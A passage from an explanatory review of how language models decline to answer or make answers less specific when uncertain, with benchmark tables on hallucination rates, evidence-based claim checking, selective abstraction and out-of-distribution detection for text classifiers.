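| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

ChatGPT Astra's answers were much more reliable than those of the other models, but it answered far fewer questions. It chose the right option for about 34% of all the questions, compared with 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, so it must have declined many questions that Sol answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 declined almost half the questions, yet its answers were no more accurate than those of Gemini, which answered nearly every question. Either Sonnet has less of the relevant knowledge, or it is poor at declining the questions it would get wrong.

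Every model should have abstained when the right option was removed, but the abstention rate rose by only five percentage points on average. Astra chose a wrong option for about 3% of questions when the right one was present and for 26% when it was not. It seems to choose partly by comparing the listed options with each other, even when none is good, as a softmax does with known classes. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some answers in the key may be wrong.

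Another benchmark tests factual recall without multiple-choice options. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A medical or legal system would usually need a stricter rule.

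On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest index, 44 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43. Fable 5.1 gets 67% of the questions right, so its index implies that it gets about 24% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to nearly three in four of the questions it does not get right.

Artificial Analysis calls this last share the hallucination rate. A model can keep it low by declining to answer almost every question, and the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belongs to a model with only about a billion parameters. The rate can also rise while the overall score improves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

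Abstention has improved much more in some situations than in others. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, compares Claude Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. When a request needed a tool the model lacked, Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. On questions with false premises, the honesty rate rose only from 76% to 80%.

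### Checking scientific claims against evidence

An outside score does not have to come from the language model. In Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a second network checks the evidence:

1. A language model breaks a scientific claim or question into separate conditions and marks the critical ones.
2. The second network estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition.
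3. Fixed rules turn these estimates into an answer. For example, if the evidence contradicts a critical condition, the answer is "no".
4. For each critical condition, the system takes the difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction. The largest difference, ignoring its sign, is the confidence score.

Because the score uses only the largest difference, one clear condition can give high confidence even if the evidence for the others is weak.

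The table gives the error rate in per cent on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe".

| Language model | All questions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 | 63.3 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | 62.5 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
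| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.6 |

Abstention increased the error rate with all six models at 80% and 90% coverage, although Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that it substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage. With GPT-4o mini, the least confident fifth of the answers had an error rate of about 34%, lower than that of the answers the system kept. The confidence score was more useful at low coverage, since the AURC was below the full-coverage error rate for every model.

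On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% to 51% at 80% coverage, but this result is hard to interpret. When the researchers turned off the evidence check, the system answered "not enough information" every time and scored 100%. Every test claim must therefore have had that label, so the test could not measure whether the system can tell true claims from false ones.

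### Less specific answers instead of none

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and withholding all of it because one date is doubtful wastes the rest. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones, a method they call selective abstraction:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It states a confidence from 0 to 100 for each claim.
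3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and states a confidence for each. A birth date might become a month, then a year, then a decade.
4. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a new text.

Coverage here is the share of the original information that remains. A claim is more informative when fewer things fit it. Of 12,352,844 people in the Wikidata database, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has an information value of 1 − ln(20,313)/ln(12,352,844) = 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people, so its value is lower, at 0.28. Risk is the share of claims for which an automated checker finds no support in Wikipedia.

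The table compares selective abstraction with deleting the doubtful claims. It gives AURC in per cent over the range of coverage that both methods reach.

| Model | Biographies: deletion → abstraction | Other topics: deletion → abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 → 7.5 | 14.0 → 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 44.6 | 36.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 → 40.3 | 15.8 → 14.0 |

Abstraction was better than deletion for all five models in the study. Goren and colleagues also compared abstraction, at equal coverage, with prompting the model to be only as specific as its confidence allows. Averaged over the models, abstraction's error rate was 12.0 points lower on biographies and 9.6 points lower on other topics. Much of the advantage over deletion remained when the model rewrote each doubtful claim freely, without a graded series of versions. AURC was then only 7% to 8% worse on average than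 with selective abstraction.

Confident errors can remain after a threshold is applied. A small model, for example, wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims lacked support. A threshold of 75 changed the birth date from "August 4 1899" to "the 1890s", which is correct because Cukor was born on 7 July 1899. But the text still gave his date of death as 11 August 1993. He died in January 1983. At this threshold, the error rate was 38% and 68% of the information remained. At a threshold of 98, the error rate fell to 17%, but only 18% of the information remained.

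Goren and colleagues can also use calibration prompts to set the threshold for a target risk. The measured risk was close to the target on average, though it varied between runs. In a manual check of 500 claims, about 8% of those the checker marked as supported were unsupported, so a measured risk of a few per cent could be well below the true risk.

In their tests, stated confidence ranked claims better than either token probability or the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a claim is true. Stated confidence did poorly in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, but with a much smaller model and harder questions, so neither result shows which score is best in general.

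### Image scores and findings applied to text

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested scores from image research on a language model they had fine-tuned to label online comments as toxic or harmless. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with ID inputs as the positive class. For the last column, they also trained the model on OOD text generated by another language model.

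| OOD text | MSP | Energy | ReAct | Trained on artificial OOD text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 100 | 96 | 97 | 0 |
| Film reviews | 92 | 70 | 62 | 10 |
| Toxic and harmless statements from another source | 93 | 85 | 84 | 13 |

The three scores accepted almost all the mathematics problems, even though these are very different from online comments. The scores did better in some other tests; for example, ReAct accepted only 24% of the mathematics problems when used with a classifier for harmful chatbot responses. As with images, the ranking of the scores depends on the data, and training on outliers helps when the outliers resemble the inputs the system later receives.

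The last row has the same labelling problem as the image benchmarks, since the classifier could label some of those statements correctly. Abbas and colleagues therefore also measured the error rate on the accepted inputs. The energy score hardly reduced this rate in any of four tests, while the model trained on artificial OOD text did best. This agrees with the finding on images that how well a score detects OOD inputs is a poor guide to how useful it is for abstention.

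*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* notes that calibration and ranking are separate properties for text, as they are for images. Confident errors also limit abstention in both settings. Qwen gives some wrong answers with zero semantic entropy, so abstaining when semantic entropy is high does not catch them.

It is less clear how energy or ReAct would work on free-form answers. A classifier computes one set of logits per input, while a language model computes a new set for every token. Averaging the scores over a long answer could hide one wrong name or date. These studies also did not measure what people decide after a language model declines to answer. Chatbot users could misread "I don't know" as a sign that the answer is no, as the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues may have done with withheld predictions.
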